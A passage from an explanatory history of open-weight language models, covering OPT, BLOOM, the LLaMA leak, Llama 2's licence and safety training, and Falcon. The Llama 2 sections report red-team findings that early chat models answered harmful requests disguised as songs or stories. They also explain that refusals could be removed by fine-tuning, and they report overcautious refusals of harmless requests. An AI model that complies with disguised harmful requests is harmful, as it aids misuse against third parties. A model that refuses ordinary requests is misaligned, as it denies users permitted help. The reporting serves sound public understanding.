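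Meta also published the logbook that engineers kept while supervising the training from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022. It recorded problems that research papers normally leave out. Hardware failures forced the team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and to replace more than 100 machines. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) estimates that there were also more than 70 automatic restarts. When the model's error suddenly rose instead of falling, the engineers went back to an earlier saved copy and continued with a lower learning rate, which makes each adjustment to the weights smaller. They also tried a different training algorithm, but progress stalled and they changed back. *OPT-175B*, a technical note on the run, calculates that the machines were doing productive work only 52 to 59 per cent of the time.

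The logbook qualifies EleutherAI's claim that almost anyone could follow GPT-3's recipe. Meta had the published settings, a thousand processors and experienced staff, but still had to improvise for two months. Publishing the details made the next attempt easier for others.

### BLOOM, a public consortium's model

In July 2022, BigScience released BLOOM, a 176B-parameter model slightly larger than GPT-3, and let anyone download it. The project grew out of an effort by Hugging Face and French researchers in natural language processing. More than 1,200 people registered to take part, and hundreds contributed directly. A French public grant gave them time on Jean Zay, a state-funded supercomputer, where they trained the model on 384 A100 GPUs for about three and a half months.

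BLOOM was also less centred on English. Its training data covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, *BLOOM*, 2022). The model translated well between many major languages but failed almost completely between Swahili and Yoruba, which made up only a tiny part of the data.

BigScience wanted to share BLOOM widely while discouraging harmful uses, so it wrote a new licence, the Responsible AI License (RAIL), with 13 restrictions. Among other things, users may not use BLOOM to break the law, exploit children or give medical advice, or pass off its text as human writing. *From RAIL to Open RAIL* explains that the restrictions also cover models derived from BLOOM by fine-tuning or distillation. The source code has an ordinary open-source licence without these restrictions.

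The terms of BLOOM's licence confused people. In a Hugging Face discussion, *bigscience BLOOM is a non-commercial model*, the user Louis-P asked whether the licence ruled out commercial use. BigScience replied that it did not in general, but that anyone building a product on BLOOM had to pass on the restrictions. According to *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, so many people asked whether they could redistribute the model, which the licence allowed, that BigScience put the word "open" in the name of its next licence.

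Enforcement was a harder problem. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023) considers a case under that later licence in which a company improves a BigScience model and someone uses the improved version to harass another person. It is unclear whether the victim, the company or BigScience could sue the harasser for breaking the licence.

Two other very large models came out that summer. In June, the Russian internet company Yandex published YaLM-100B, which has 100B parameters, under the Apache 2.0 licence. In August, Tsinghua University in Beijing released GLM-130B, a 130B-parameter model for Chinese and English.

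### What Meta's gate achieved

Meta's screening probably kept OPT-175B away from casual misusers and ensured that the first users had a research purpose. But the protection was small. Anyone could download the smaller OPT models, and Le Scao and colleagues found that OPT's scores on one set of language tests improved only very slightly with size. Within about ten weeks, the public also had access to models of similar scale, YaLM-100B and BLOOM. Many people also lacked the hardware to run OPT-175B, which required 16 data-centre graphics processors even with Meta's efficient software.

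Researchers had to wait for approval and might not receive it, but gating let Meta learn who wanted the model and what they wanted it for. Meta described the arrangement as a first step and said it would gather researchers' feedback before considering wider access. It used the same method for LLaMA in 2023, and the weights leaked.

### How far the open models lagged

By mid-2022 the largest open-weight models were close to the original GPT-3 on standard tests. Zhang and colleagues found that OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of 16 tasks and did worse on three, with erratic results on the rest. OPT-175B fell further behind when the prompt included worked examples. BLOOM generally did worse than OPT-175B when the prompt contained no examples and as well or better when it contained one, although both models scored near chance on several tests.

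The gap was wider in ordinary use. OPT-175B responded poorly to direct instructions, and tended to write an imaginary conversation beginning with the instruction instead of carrying it out. It repeated itself, and it produced toxic text more often than GPT-3, probably because Meta had trained it on a lot of unmoderated discussion from Reddit. Zhang and colleagues called the technology "premature for commercial deployment". OpenAI had by then developed InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. The open models had taken about two years to approach the GPT-3 of 2020, and they were further behind the models OpenAI was selling by 2022.

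Few people used OPT-175B and BLOOM, partly because a business could get better results from OpenAI's API without buying or renting a rack of processors. OPT's licence also forbade commercial use. An API was enough for much research on how models behave, too. *Publication decisions for large language models* estimates that the two models together advanced performance on practical tasks by only about half a month. It predicted that they would at least double the amount of relevant research, but would not speed up the leading laboratories, which already had better models.

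The same weaknesses kept public alarm low. A propagandist needed expensive hardware and technical skill to get mediocre text out of BLOOM, and most people had not yet used a chatbot that made the technology's power obvious, because OpenAI did not launch ChatGPT until November 2022. Meta's science model Galactica did cause an outcry that month, but mainly through a demo that anyone could try in a browser. Meta withdrew the demo within days. Open-weight models became much more controversial in 2023, when capable ones became small enough to run on a personal computer.

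## Early 2023: LLaMA is given to researchers and leaks

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. LLaMA was a family of four models with 7B, 13B, 33B and 65B parameters. As with OPT-175B, Meta released the models for non-commercial research and approved applicants case by case. This time, it required an application even for the smallest model.

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) repeated the argument Meta had made for OPT, that limited access held back research on the flaws of large models. It added that smaller models would let people without much computing power take part in this research. Meta said it restricted access to LLaMA to prevent misuse.

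The New York Times (2023) later reported a commercial motive. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had long argued that outside developers would improve open technology faster than Meta could alone, which would help the company catch up. Meta's legal and policy teams objected, and the chief legal officer, Jennifer Newstead, warned chief executive Mark Zuckerberg that openness could attract regulators. Zuckerberg wanted to release something quickly and went ahead. This account relies on unnamed insiders, but it fits what LeCun told The New York Times that May, in an interview reprinted by the NZ Herald: "The platform that will win will be the open one."

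### Small models trained on more text

LLaMA's main technical idea was to train fairly small models on an unusually large amount of text. Earlier research had found that, for a fixed training budget, a smaller model trained on more text beats a larger one trained on less, and had recommended about 200 billion tokens for a 10B model. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) went much further in *LLaMA* because they also considered the cost of running the model. A developer pays for training once but for computing every time someone uses the model, so extra training can be worth the money if it makes a small model good enough to replace a large one. Their 7B model was still improving after a trillion tokens.

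The 13B model showed the benefit. It had less than a tenth of GPT-3's parameters but was trained on a trillion tokens, compared with about 300 billion for GPT-3. On seven common-sense reasoning tests with scores for both models, it scored higher on five and lower on two. Its largest lead was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where it scored 78.1 per cent to GPT-3's 60.5. Most of the other differences were small, such as 79.2 to 78.9 on HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of a passage. The 13B model also scored two to three points higher on reading comprehension exams written for Chinese schoolchildren.

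These results put the 13B model roughly level with GPT-3, or slightly ahead. But Touvron and colleagues took GPT-3's scores from OpenAI's 2020 paper, so the comparison was with the original model, not ChatGPT. The 65B model was competitive with Google's 540B-parameter PaLM but scored a few points lower on an exam covering many academic subjects.

The difference in size mattered more than the scores. OPT-175B needed 16 data-centre processors to run, whereas the 13B LLaMA needed one. This made LLaMA far more attractive to people outside large institutions, including many whom Meta would not approve for access.

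### How the weights got out

About a week after the announcement, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan for downloading LLaMA through BitTorrent. The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* dates the post to 3 March. Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023) puts it on Thursday, which was 2 March, and gives the poster's username as "llamanon".

The files spread faster because of a mistake by the leaker. Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts as shawwn, started downloading the torrent and found a working link to Meta's own server among the files. Presser published a script that used this link. Meta disabled the link about two hours later, and within another 90 minutes Presser had copied everything to a different hosting service and changed the script to fetch it from there. By 5 March anyone with a fast connection could download all four models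 in under two hours. (Presser had also compiled Books3, a collection of books on which Meta trained LLaMA.)

The leaked files were genuine. Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer with access to Meta's official version, compared the two for The Verge and found that they matched. Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice (*Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*) that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but that its release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness.

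By then, Meta was already asking websites to remove copies. On 20 March Meta (2023), through an agent, sent the code-hosting site GitHub a copyright notice about Presser's script. GitHub applied it to the original repository and its copies, 403 in all. This did little to contain the model, because the repository held only instructions for downloading the weights, which were stored elsewhere. Presser filed a counter-notice arguing that copyright did not protect the material. GitHub then restored the page, and Meta appears to have taken no further legal action, according to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*. Meta's legal position was uncertain because a training program, not a human author, produces a model's weights.

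Who leaked LLaMA is still unknown. Some people speculated that a Meta employee had done it. Presser doubted this, because the link in the torrent looked like the kind Meta sent to each approved applicant, and thought Meta could probably trace it. That makes an approved applicant the most likely source, though someone else could have obtained an applicant's link. The Decoder repeated anonymous claims by Reddit users that Meta had approved people without asking much.

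Even careful checks might not have prevented a leak, because so many people received the model. The New York Times reported that Meta released LLaMA to 4,000 outside researchers and soon had more than 100,000 requests. By comparison, Meta had approved 668 organisations and individuals in OPT-175B's first 12 weeks. If each recipient independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the files, the chance of no leak would be about 51 per cent with 668 recipients and 2 per cent with 4,000. The true odds are unknown, but each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

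### Running LLaMA at home

Obtaining LLaMA was now easy, but running the largest version still required expensive hardware. At two bytes (16 bits) per parameter, the 65B model's weights take up 130 gigabytes of memory. Quantised to four bits, or half a byte, they take up about 33. The table gives the figures for all four sizes. A running model needs some additional memory.

| Model | Training text (tokens) | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
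|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 1.0 trillion | 13 GB | 3 GB |
| LLaMA 13B | 1.0 trillion | 26 GB | 7 GB |
| LLaMA 33B | 1.4 trillion | 65 GB | 16 GB |
| LLaMA 65B | 1.4 trillion | 130 GB | 33 GB |

At 16 bits, even the 13B model was too big for the best gaming graphics cards of the time, which had 24 gigabytes of memory. At four bits, the 33B model could fit on one of these cards, and the 65B model could fit in the main memory of a well-equipped desktop computer. One user reported running the 65B model at eight bits on a single rented data-centre processor for $1.50 an hour.

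In March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, free software that ran LLaMA at four bits on an ordinary computer's main processor, without a graphics card. Willison's *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* recorded how quickly others built on it. On 12 March another developer released a tool that installed and started LLaMA with two short commands. On 13 March someone ran llama.cpp on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token. The next day an older Pixel 5 produced one token per second. At those speeds, a paragraph of 100 words, or roughly 130 tokens, would have taken nearly an hour on the Pixel 6 and about two minutes on the Pixel 5.

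LLaMA was still awkward to use. It continued the text it was given, so users got better results by typing the beginning of an answer than by asking a question. Many early users thought the model was poor. Presser traced much of the problem to Meta's sample code, which lacked a setting to discourage repetition. After correcting the code, Presser found the output much closer to GPT-3's.

### Alpaca and Vicuna

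Researchers at Stanford University soon used a form of distillation to make LLaMA follow instructions. They had OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a model in the GPT-3.5 series, generate 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, then fine-tuned the 7B LLaMA on them. Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023), published on 13 March, reports that the fine-tuning took three hours on eight rented processors and cost less than $100. The whole project cost under $600, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023).

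The five student authors compared answers from Alpaca and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. They preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. The instructions covered everyday tasks such as writing emails and social media posts, so the test showed that Alpaca could write a plausible reply to a common request. It was too small to show that the models were equal even at these tasks, because with 179 comparisons, chance alone could move the result by about seven percentage points either way. The judges were also not independent, since they had built Alpaca.

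The research group LMSYS released Vicuna on 30 March. It spent around $300 fine-tuning the 13B LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on a sharing site. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) reported that the model reached more than 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". Vicuna had learned to imitate ChatGPT's manner, and an automatic judge may reward a fluent, confident style even when the facts are wrong.

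Alpaca and Vicuna showed that a small team could cheaply turn a good open-weight model into a usable chatbot, but they did not show that it could build such a model at low cost. Their spending covered only the last step, after Meta had trained LLaMA and OpenAI had trained the models that supplied the examples. Training the 65B LLaMA alone took about three weeks on 2,048 processors.

In early May the website SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo in which a Google engineer argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", a lasting advantage that competitors could not copy, and that open-source developers working with models like LLaMA could overtake both. The memo was one employee's opinion, not company policy. Its argument was strongest for adapting existing models cheaply, which large companies had treated as their own speciality and outsiders had learned to do in weeks. It was weaker for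 building the underlying models, because the outsiders depended on Meta continuing to publish them. LLaMA's licence also prevented companies from selling products based on it, which gave other groups a reason to build their own versions. The start-up Together ran a project called RedPajama to recreate LLaMA's training data for models with fewer restrictions.

### Fraud, spam and the case for access

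After the leak, cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Moussa Doumbouya, a researcher on the Stanford team, got its Alpaca chatbot to explain how to dispose of a dead body and to write comments supporting Hitler's views, and told colleagues that releasing it would be like leaving a grenade in a grocery store. Stanford took the public demo down within days.

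Vipul Ved Prakash, Together's chief executive, who had helped build a widely used anti-spam system, told VentureBeat that spammers would not bother with LLaMA because they had much cheaper ways to write messages. This is convincing for bulk spam, where one text goes to millions of people, but it does not address Ladish's worry about messages tailored to each victim. Those are expensive for a person to write. With LLaMA running on a processor rented at $1.50 an hour, they would cost very little, provided that the model wrote them well enough.

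Others pointed to the lack of visible harm so far. The researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote that people had long predicted a wave of malicious use but that there seemed to be no documented cases. They excluded cheating by students and websites full of machine-written filler because the people responsible did not intend harm. Presser similarly noted that the full version of GPT-2 had once alarmed people, but hardly anyone worried about it four years later. Both arguments relied on experience with models that were weaker, harder to run or under a company's supervision, so they were only modest evidence about LLaMA.

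LeCun thought social networks were the place to stop harmful text, because they could limit its spread whatever model had produced it. That would help against public propaganda but not much against fraud by private message or telephone.

Supporters of the leak said it widened research and prevented a few companies from controlling the technology. Independent programmers gained a great deal, because most had little chance of getting Meta's approval and many of those improving llama.cpp needed the weights to test their work. The case is weaker for universities, which Meta had invited to apply, so Alpaca and Vicuna are better evidence for the value of the gated release than of the leak. Stella Biderman, the director of EleutherAI, supported open models but told The Verge that breaking the terms of a release made in good faith would make it harder to share models in future.

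### The senators' letter

On 6 June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democratic and Republican leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Zuckerberg about the "leak" (their quotation marks). They accepted that open models could help researchers find flaws and could stop a few companies from dominating AI. But they argued that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread, and that it appeared not to have conducted "any meaningful risk assessment". Meta's paper measured bias and toxicity but gave few details about preventing abuse, and the senators compared it unfavourably with OpenAI's documents on GPT-4.

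The senators' main example was a request to write a note pretending to be someone's son and asking for money. ChatGPT refused, but LLaMA wrote the note. This was a fair description of the two products, though LLaMA had never been trained to refuse requests, and anyone with the weights could have removed such training. The actual uses of LLaMA they cited were fairly minor: people had automated their conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford had withdrawn its Alpaca demo. They described spam and cybercrime as easy to imagine.

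The senators asked nine questions and wanted answers by 15 June. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and how it had vetted them, what it had done to prevent a leak, and what it had done since to track misuse. They also asked whether Meta had considered offering an API instead, whether it had a policy on which models were too capable to publish, and whether it had trained LLaMA on its users' private data.

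The New York Times later reported that Meta's lawyers and policy staff had raised the danger of misuse before the release. This partly answers the first charge, because it means the company had not overlooked the danger. But a debate among executives does not amount to a risk assessment, and the senators were right that Meta had published nothing to show it had tested how useful LLaMA would be to a fraudster.

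Some researchers defended Meta. Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, told VentureBeat that LLaMA was less capable than the largest closed models and not an unacceptable risk. He also thought that withholding it would have made little difference, since a research institute in Abu Dhabi had just published a better model, Falcon 40B. However, Falcon came out about three months after LLaMA, and by then the leak had led to llama.cpp and many chatbots.

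Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat on the letter, but told staff that week that Meta remained committed to an "open science-based approach to AI research". In July Meta published Llama 2 for anyone to download and allowed most companies to use it commercially.

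## July 2023: Llama 2 and the commercial licence

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, less than five months after LLaMA. Zuckerberg consulted people who favoured publishing the weights, people who opposed it and some in between. LeCun told Fortune (2024) that Zuckerberg then made the decision himself, saying, "Okay, we're just going to do it." Zuckerberg told investors in Meta's *Second Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2023) that far more people had adopted LLaMA than Meta expected, and that this had encouraged it to make Llama 2.

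Applicants no longer had to show Meta that they were researchers. Anyone could enter their contact details, accept the licence and download the weights, and most companies could build products on them without paying. Meta published the model in three sizes (7B, 13B and 70B). Each came as a base model, which continues the text it is given, and as Llama 2-Chat, a version fine-tuned for conversation.

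Llama 2 was also a better model than LLaMA. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *Llama 2* that they trained it on 2 trillion tokens, 40 per cent more than were used for the largest LLaMA, and doubled the amount of text it could process at once. The 70B model scored 68.9 per cent on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects, close to the 70.0 per cent of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 but well below GPT-4's 86.4. It was much weaker at programming, solving 29.9 per cent of the problems in a standard test, compared with 48.1 for GPT-3.5 and 67.0 for GPT-4.

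Microsoft was Meta's "preferred partner" for the launch. Its customers could fine-tune and run Llama 2 on Azure, its cloud computing service, which added content filters by default (Microsoft, 2023). Microsoft already had an exclusive licence to GPT-3's technology, so it now profited from both OpenAI's closed models and their main open-weight competitor. Amazon also offered Llama 2 from the first day, according to Axios' *Meta releases latest AI model for commercial use* (2023).

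### Whom the licence restricted

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* excluded any company whose products, together with those of its affiliates, had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release. Such a company had to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta could refuse at its discretion. Robison (2023), in *Meta’s new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, listed Snapchat, TikTok and WeChat among the services that appeared to be over the limit. Google and Apple also exceeded it. The licence counted users only at the time of release, so a start-up that passed the limit later would not need a separate licence.

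Zuckerberg told investors that the clause was aimed at companies like Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which would resell Llama 2 through their cloud services and should give Meta part of the revenue. That explains only some of the clause's effects. It also covered Snapchat, which does not rent out computing power, and it let cloud companies with few users host Llama 2 for free. Rajesh Kandaswamy, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Robison that Meta seemed to want to stop its large competitors from benefiting, which better fits a limit based on user numbers.

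A second restriction, which affected many more developers, barred anyone from using Llama 2 or its outputs to improve any other large language model. This limited distillation, the method behind Alpaca. A university or start-up could use answers from the 70B Llama 2 to train the 7B version, but not to train Falcon or a model of its own. The licence made no exception for academic research. Meta itself used distillation, training the smaller chat models on the 70B model's best answers. Meta would have had trouble catching violators, since generated text doesn't show which model wrote it.

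The acceptable-use policy prohibited crimes such as fraud, harassment and writing malware, along with spam, disinformation and passing off the model's output as human. It was unlikely to deter fraudsters, but it mattered more to law-abiding organisations because it also banned using the model for military work, in the nuclear industry or to operate critical infrastructure. An arms manufacturer or electricity grid operator that broke these rules could lose its licence and would have to delete the model.

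### The argument over "open source"

Meta called Llama 2 open source, and the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of the term, asked it to stop. Under that definition, a licence may not discriminate against any group of people or field of work. In *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the OSI objected that the user limit discriminated against some users and the acceptable-use policy against some fields of work. It argued that nobody can predict which uses will prove valuable, and gave the example of Linux, an open-source operating system whose core now runs in medical devices and rockets.

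OSI's director, Stefano Maffulli, also worried about depending on Meta. If the company ceased to exist, nobody could grant the permission that large users needed under its licence. A Meta spokesperson answered that the company had written "a bespoke commercial license" that balanced access with protection against misuse, as Chan and Hays (2023) reported in *Meta's new 'open source' Llama 2 AI model isn't so open*. This defended the licence's terms but did not address whether Llama 2 should be called open source. OSI did not object to Meta's wish to limit competitors. It was right that the licence did not meet the definition of open source, and it repeated the complaint about the Llama 3 licences.

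The difference had little practical effect on most small companies. Nathan Lambert, a research scientist at Hugging Face, told Robison that Llama 2 was "far more open" than other leading language models of recent years, though it was not fully open source.

### How Meta trained the chat models to refuse

LLaMA had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, which the two senators had criticised in June. Meta used three methods to make Llama 2-Chat safer. It first had annotators write prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, together with safe replies for the model to imitate. After a few thousand examples, it moved to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which annotators compared two answers to the same prompt and chose the safer one. Meta used their choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers, and then trained the chat model to produce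 answers that scored well. It used a separate reward model for helpfulness, because an answer such as bomb-making instructions can be helpful to the person asking but unsafe.

In the third method, context distillation, Meta added an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" to a hostile prompt, which usually produced a safer answer. Meta then trained the model to give that answer without the instruction, but only where the safety reward model scored it higher than the original answer.

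Touvron and colleagues illustrate the effect with a request for a scam email asking for $10,000. An early version of the model wrote a plea from a traveller who had been robbed, while the final version refused. The senators had used a similar example when criticising LLaMA.

### What the red team found

More than 350 people red-teamed the models, including Meta employees, contractors and outside specialists in subjects such as cybersecurity, election fraud and civil rights. They found that early versions often complied when someone disguised a harmful request as a song or story, or phrased it in positive language. Some versions called a request inappropriate and then answered it anyway. Meta used the testers' conversations as training data and had them test the next version.

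Over several rounds of testing, the number of prompts that produced a prohibited answer from the 7B model fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per tester per hour. On average, each new version resisted 90 per cent of the attacks that had succeeded in earlier rounds. At the final rate, 100 testers would still have found about 45 successful prompts every hour, and Llama 2 was about to have far more than 100 users.

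In a separate test, people rated several chat models' answers to about 2,000 hostile prompts. Llama 2-Chat broke the safety rules about as often as ChatGPT or less often, depending on its size. But Meta wrote the rules, and it concedes in its paper that they probably favoured its own models. Testing covered only English output, although some attacks used other languages. The testers also checked whether the models could help someone make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Touvron and colleagues describe the findings as "marginal" and say Meta dealt with them, but don't give enough detail for an outsider to judge.

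The training also made the models overcautious at times. Meta tested this with 210 harmless requests that sounded dangerous, such as asking for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. Llama 2-Chat sometimes refused these because of a single word. It wrongly refused about 0.05 per cent of ordinary requests.

Meta also trained a 34B model but delayed releasing both the base and chat versions because it had not had time to red-team them sufficiently. The delay did little to limit misuse because the stronger 70B model was already available. It mainly kept users from getting a chat model that Meta had not finished checking.

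### Why the safeguards did not cover the base models

Meta applied all this safety work to the chat models. It also published the base models they were fine-tuned from, which had not been trained to refuse anything. On a test of hateful language, 24.6 per cent of the 70B base model's outputs were toxic, slightly more than for the largest LLaMA, compared with 0.01 per cent for the 70B chat version. Meta had chosen not to filter the training text heavily, partly because a model trained on hate speech can be better at detecting it.

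Someone who wanted a chatbot without refusals could therefore start from a base model and teach it to follow instructions, leaving out the safety examples. Alpaca had shown that such training was cheap. Meta made the job easier by explaining its methods in its paper and reporting that 27,540 handwritten examples were enough for the first stage of chat training. A user could also fine-tune the chat version to remove its refusals.

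Meta told developers to take particular care with the base models and published a guide to responsible use. This advice helped people who wanted to build a safe product, as did the chat models, which gave them a good starting point. But Meta was relying on its licence to guard against deliberate misuse. Publishing only the chat versions would have made the safeguards slightly harder to remove, but researchers and companies would have lost the base models, which are often easier to adapt to specialised tasks.

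### Why Meta gave the model away

In its announcement, Meta (2023) argued that publishing Llama 2 would let businesses and researchers use technology they could not afford to build. Training the models had taken 3.3 million processor-hours, work that others would not need to repeat. Meta also argued that openness was safer because many outsiders would look for flaws and help fix them.

Zuckerberg based the safety argument on a comparison with ordinary open-source software, which many people inspect and repair. The comparison is only partly convincing because a programmer can often correct a faulty line of code, but nobody can identify a line in a language model that makes it write scam emails. Outsiders can find a harmful behaviour, but Meta can fix it only in later versions.

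The business case was stronger because Meta, unlike OpenAI, did not depend on selling access to its models. It earned $31.5 billion of its $32 billion in revenue that quarter from advertising and had no public cloud service. Meta could therefore give Llama 2 away without losing sales, and it planned to use the model in its own products whether or not others had it.

Zuckerberg told investors that Meta would gain if other developers adopted its technology as a standard. New engineers would already know its tools, and talented people would want to work where those tools were made. Outsiders might also find cheaper ways to run the models, as they had with LLaMA by quantising it. Even small savings would matter to a company expecting capital spending of $27 billion to $30 billion that year. Meta hoped for some income from cloud companies, but its finance chief, Susan Li, said Llama would not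 become a separate line of revenue.

Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, saw another advantage, telling Robison that a capable free model would make it harder for Google and OpenAI to compete on price. Meta did not give this as a reason, but would have benefited from cheaper AI whichever company supplied it.

### Supporters and protesters

On the day of the release, Meta (2023) published a three-sentence statement of support for its "open innovation approach", with 99 signatories. Many had a commercial interest in free models. Seven worked for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and others came from chipmakers, including Nvidia, AMD and Intel, or from companies that could build on Llama 2, such as Shopify and Dropbox. Other signatories included academics from Africa, Latin America and Asia, and the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates, whose country had just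 published Falcon. OpenUK (2023), which represents Britain's open technology sector, signed the statement despite the restrictions in the licence.

The statement covered only "today's Llama models", and Meta's announcement likewise defended openness for "today's AI models". Neither promised that Meta would publish more powerful models or said what abilities would make a model too dangerous to publish.

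The people who protested outside Meta's San Francisco office on 29 September were mainly concerned about that future policy. They demanded that Meta stop publishing weights, a practice they called "irreversible proliferation". DailyAI reported a banner reading "Don't open source doomsday". Their organiser, Holly Elmore, objected that Meta planned to keep publishing weights when other leading laboratories did not, according to insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023).

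The protesters also called Meta's existing models "fundamentally unsafe". They were right that users could remove the safeguards, but this did not make Llama 2 a catastrophic danger, because it was no better than a model OpenAI already offered to the public. They argued more persuasively that if Meta published each new model as a matter of course, it might not discover that one was dangerous until people had downloaded it.

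### Downloads over the following year

Llama-based models had more than 30 million downloads from Hugging Face by 27 September 2023, including over 10 million in the previous 30 days, according to Meta's *The Llama Ecosystem* (2023). About a year later, Meta put the total at nearly 350 million. These figures don't give the number of users, because one person or automated system can download a model many times. They also cover more than Llama 2. The first includes models derived from the original LLaMA, and the second includes Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024.

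## 2023–2026: Falcon from Abu Dhabi and Mistral from Paris

Two of Meta's early rivals in open-weight models came from outside the United States. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research centre funded by the government of Abu Dhabi, makes the Falcon models. Mistral AI is a private company that three researchers founded in Paris in April 2023. Both published weights to get attention quickly, which they wanted for different reasons. TII had public money and wanted to raise the standing of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and be able to build AI without relying on foreign laboratories. Mistral had investors who would expect revenue, and it wanted a say in European AI law.

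### Falcon-40B drops its royalties

TII, the applied research arm of the Abu Dhabi government's Advanced Technology Research Council, launched Falcon-40B on 25 May 2023 and offered computing power to the people with the best proposals for using the model, according to ITWeb Africa's *UAE's Technology Innovation Institute Launches Open-Source "Falcon 40B" Large Language Model* (2023). The launch text carried by CXO Insight ME promoted the country as well as the model, which a company's advertisement would be unlikely to do. It said the model would boost the UAE's credentials in AI and mentioned that the country had risen to 37th of 166 in a UN index of readiness for new technologies, the highest place of any Arab state.

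Falcon-40B's first licence (TII, 2023) was not open source, although TII described the model that way. Non-commercial use was free. A business had to apply for permission and then pay TII 10 per cent of any annual revenue from Falcon above $1 million, unless TII set another rate. At 10 per cent, a company earning $3 million a year from a Falcon product would have paid $200,000. The licence also counted any model trained on Falcon's outputs as derived from Falcon, so distillation did not avoid the royalty. Public statements about a derived model had to credit TII's technology by name, and this publicity may have been worth more to TII than the royalties.

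Six days after the launch, TII dropped the royalties and switched to the Apache 2.0 licence. TII's *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (2023) attributed the change to "global demand for inclusive access to AI". A royalty had never suited TII's aims very well, since TII needed users more than income, and a start-up would hesitate to build on a model that might cost it a tenth of its sales.

Falcon-40B was then first on Hugging Face's leaderboard of open models, ahead of LLaMA, but *Falcon Ascends* notes that the leaderboard tracked only four benchmarks. LLaMA does better on a broader measure, the research group Epoch AI's capability score, which combines many tests. Epoch AI's *Falcon-40B* gives Falcon 91, LLaMA 102 and GPT-4 122. On BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems, Falcon scored 37 per cent and LLaMA 58. Falcon's advantage over LLaMA was its licence, since LLaMA's barred commercial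 use.

### Training on web pages

TII tested whether it could train a good model on web pages alone. Many developers believed that a good model needed hand-picked sources such as books and scientific papers, like those in EleutherAI's Pile. TII took text from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, filtered out poor material and removed duplicates. The resulting dataset, RefinedWeb, contained about 5 trillion tokens.

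*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) compares models trained on several datasets, using 27 billion tokens for 1B models and 60 billion for 3B models. Filtering and removing duplicates both improved the results significantly. Models trained on RefinedWeb alone could match the GPT-3 series, which earlier open models had consistently failed to do. This was useful to developers who didn't have a large collection of books to train on, because web text is plentiful.

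TII trained Falcon-40B on a trillion tokens, 820 billion from the web dataset RefinedWeb and the rest from books, code, academic papers and online conversations. It published 600 billion tokens of RefinedWeb, about 12 per cent of the dataset, for others to use.

### Falcon-180B and its hosting clause

TII released a much larger model, Falcon-180B, in September 2023, about seven weeks after Llama 2. TII trained the 180-billion-parameter model on 3.5 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 processors in Amazon's cloud. Training it took roughly 4.5 times as much computing as training the largest Llama 2 model, estimated by multiplying parameters by tokens.

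*The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) ranked Falcon-180B among the world's top three language models, alongside GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 Large. Falcon-180B led Hugging Face's leaderboard for pre-trained models, but the team compared it with GPT-4 on only a limited set of tasks and left most fine-tuning and alignment work for later. It took more than 15 times as much computing as Falcon-40B, yet TII's average of test scores rose only from 67.1 to 70.3.

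Almazrouei and colleagues described the licence as permissive, but it was stricter than Apache 2.0. TII's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a company could build and sell applications with Falcon-180B and run its own copy on rented machines, but that a cloud provider needed a separate licence to sell API access to a copy shared by many customers. Few organisations had the eight data-centre processors the model typically needed. For many of the others, a shared API would have been the most practical way to use it, so the restriction mattered much more than it would have for a smaller model.

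A commentary from the European think tank Open Future, *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute* (2023), suggested that the clause protected Amazon. TII had trained the model on Amazon's cloud, and Amazon offered it to customers, apparently without being bound by the restriction. This was a guess, since there was no public information about an agreement. Either way, TII was not fully independent technically, because it had its own data, training software and model but rented the computers from an American company.

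Users on Hugging Face complained about the new terms in a discussion titled *Falcon 40B license vs 180B*. One objected that TII could later shut down a successful business by adding a line to its acceptable-use policy. People who had built on Falcon-40B did not face this risk, because TII could not revoke the Apache licence it had already granted.

### Smaller Falcons and other UAE models

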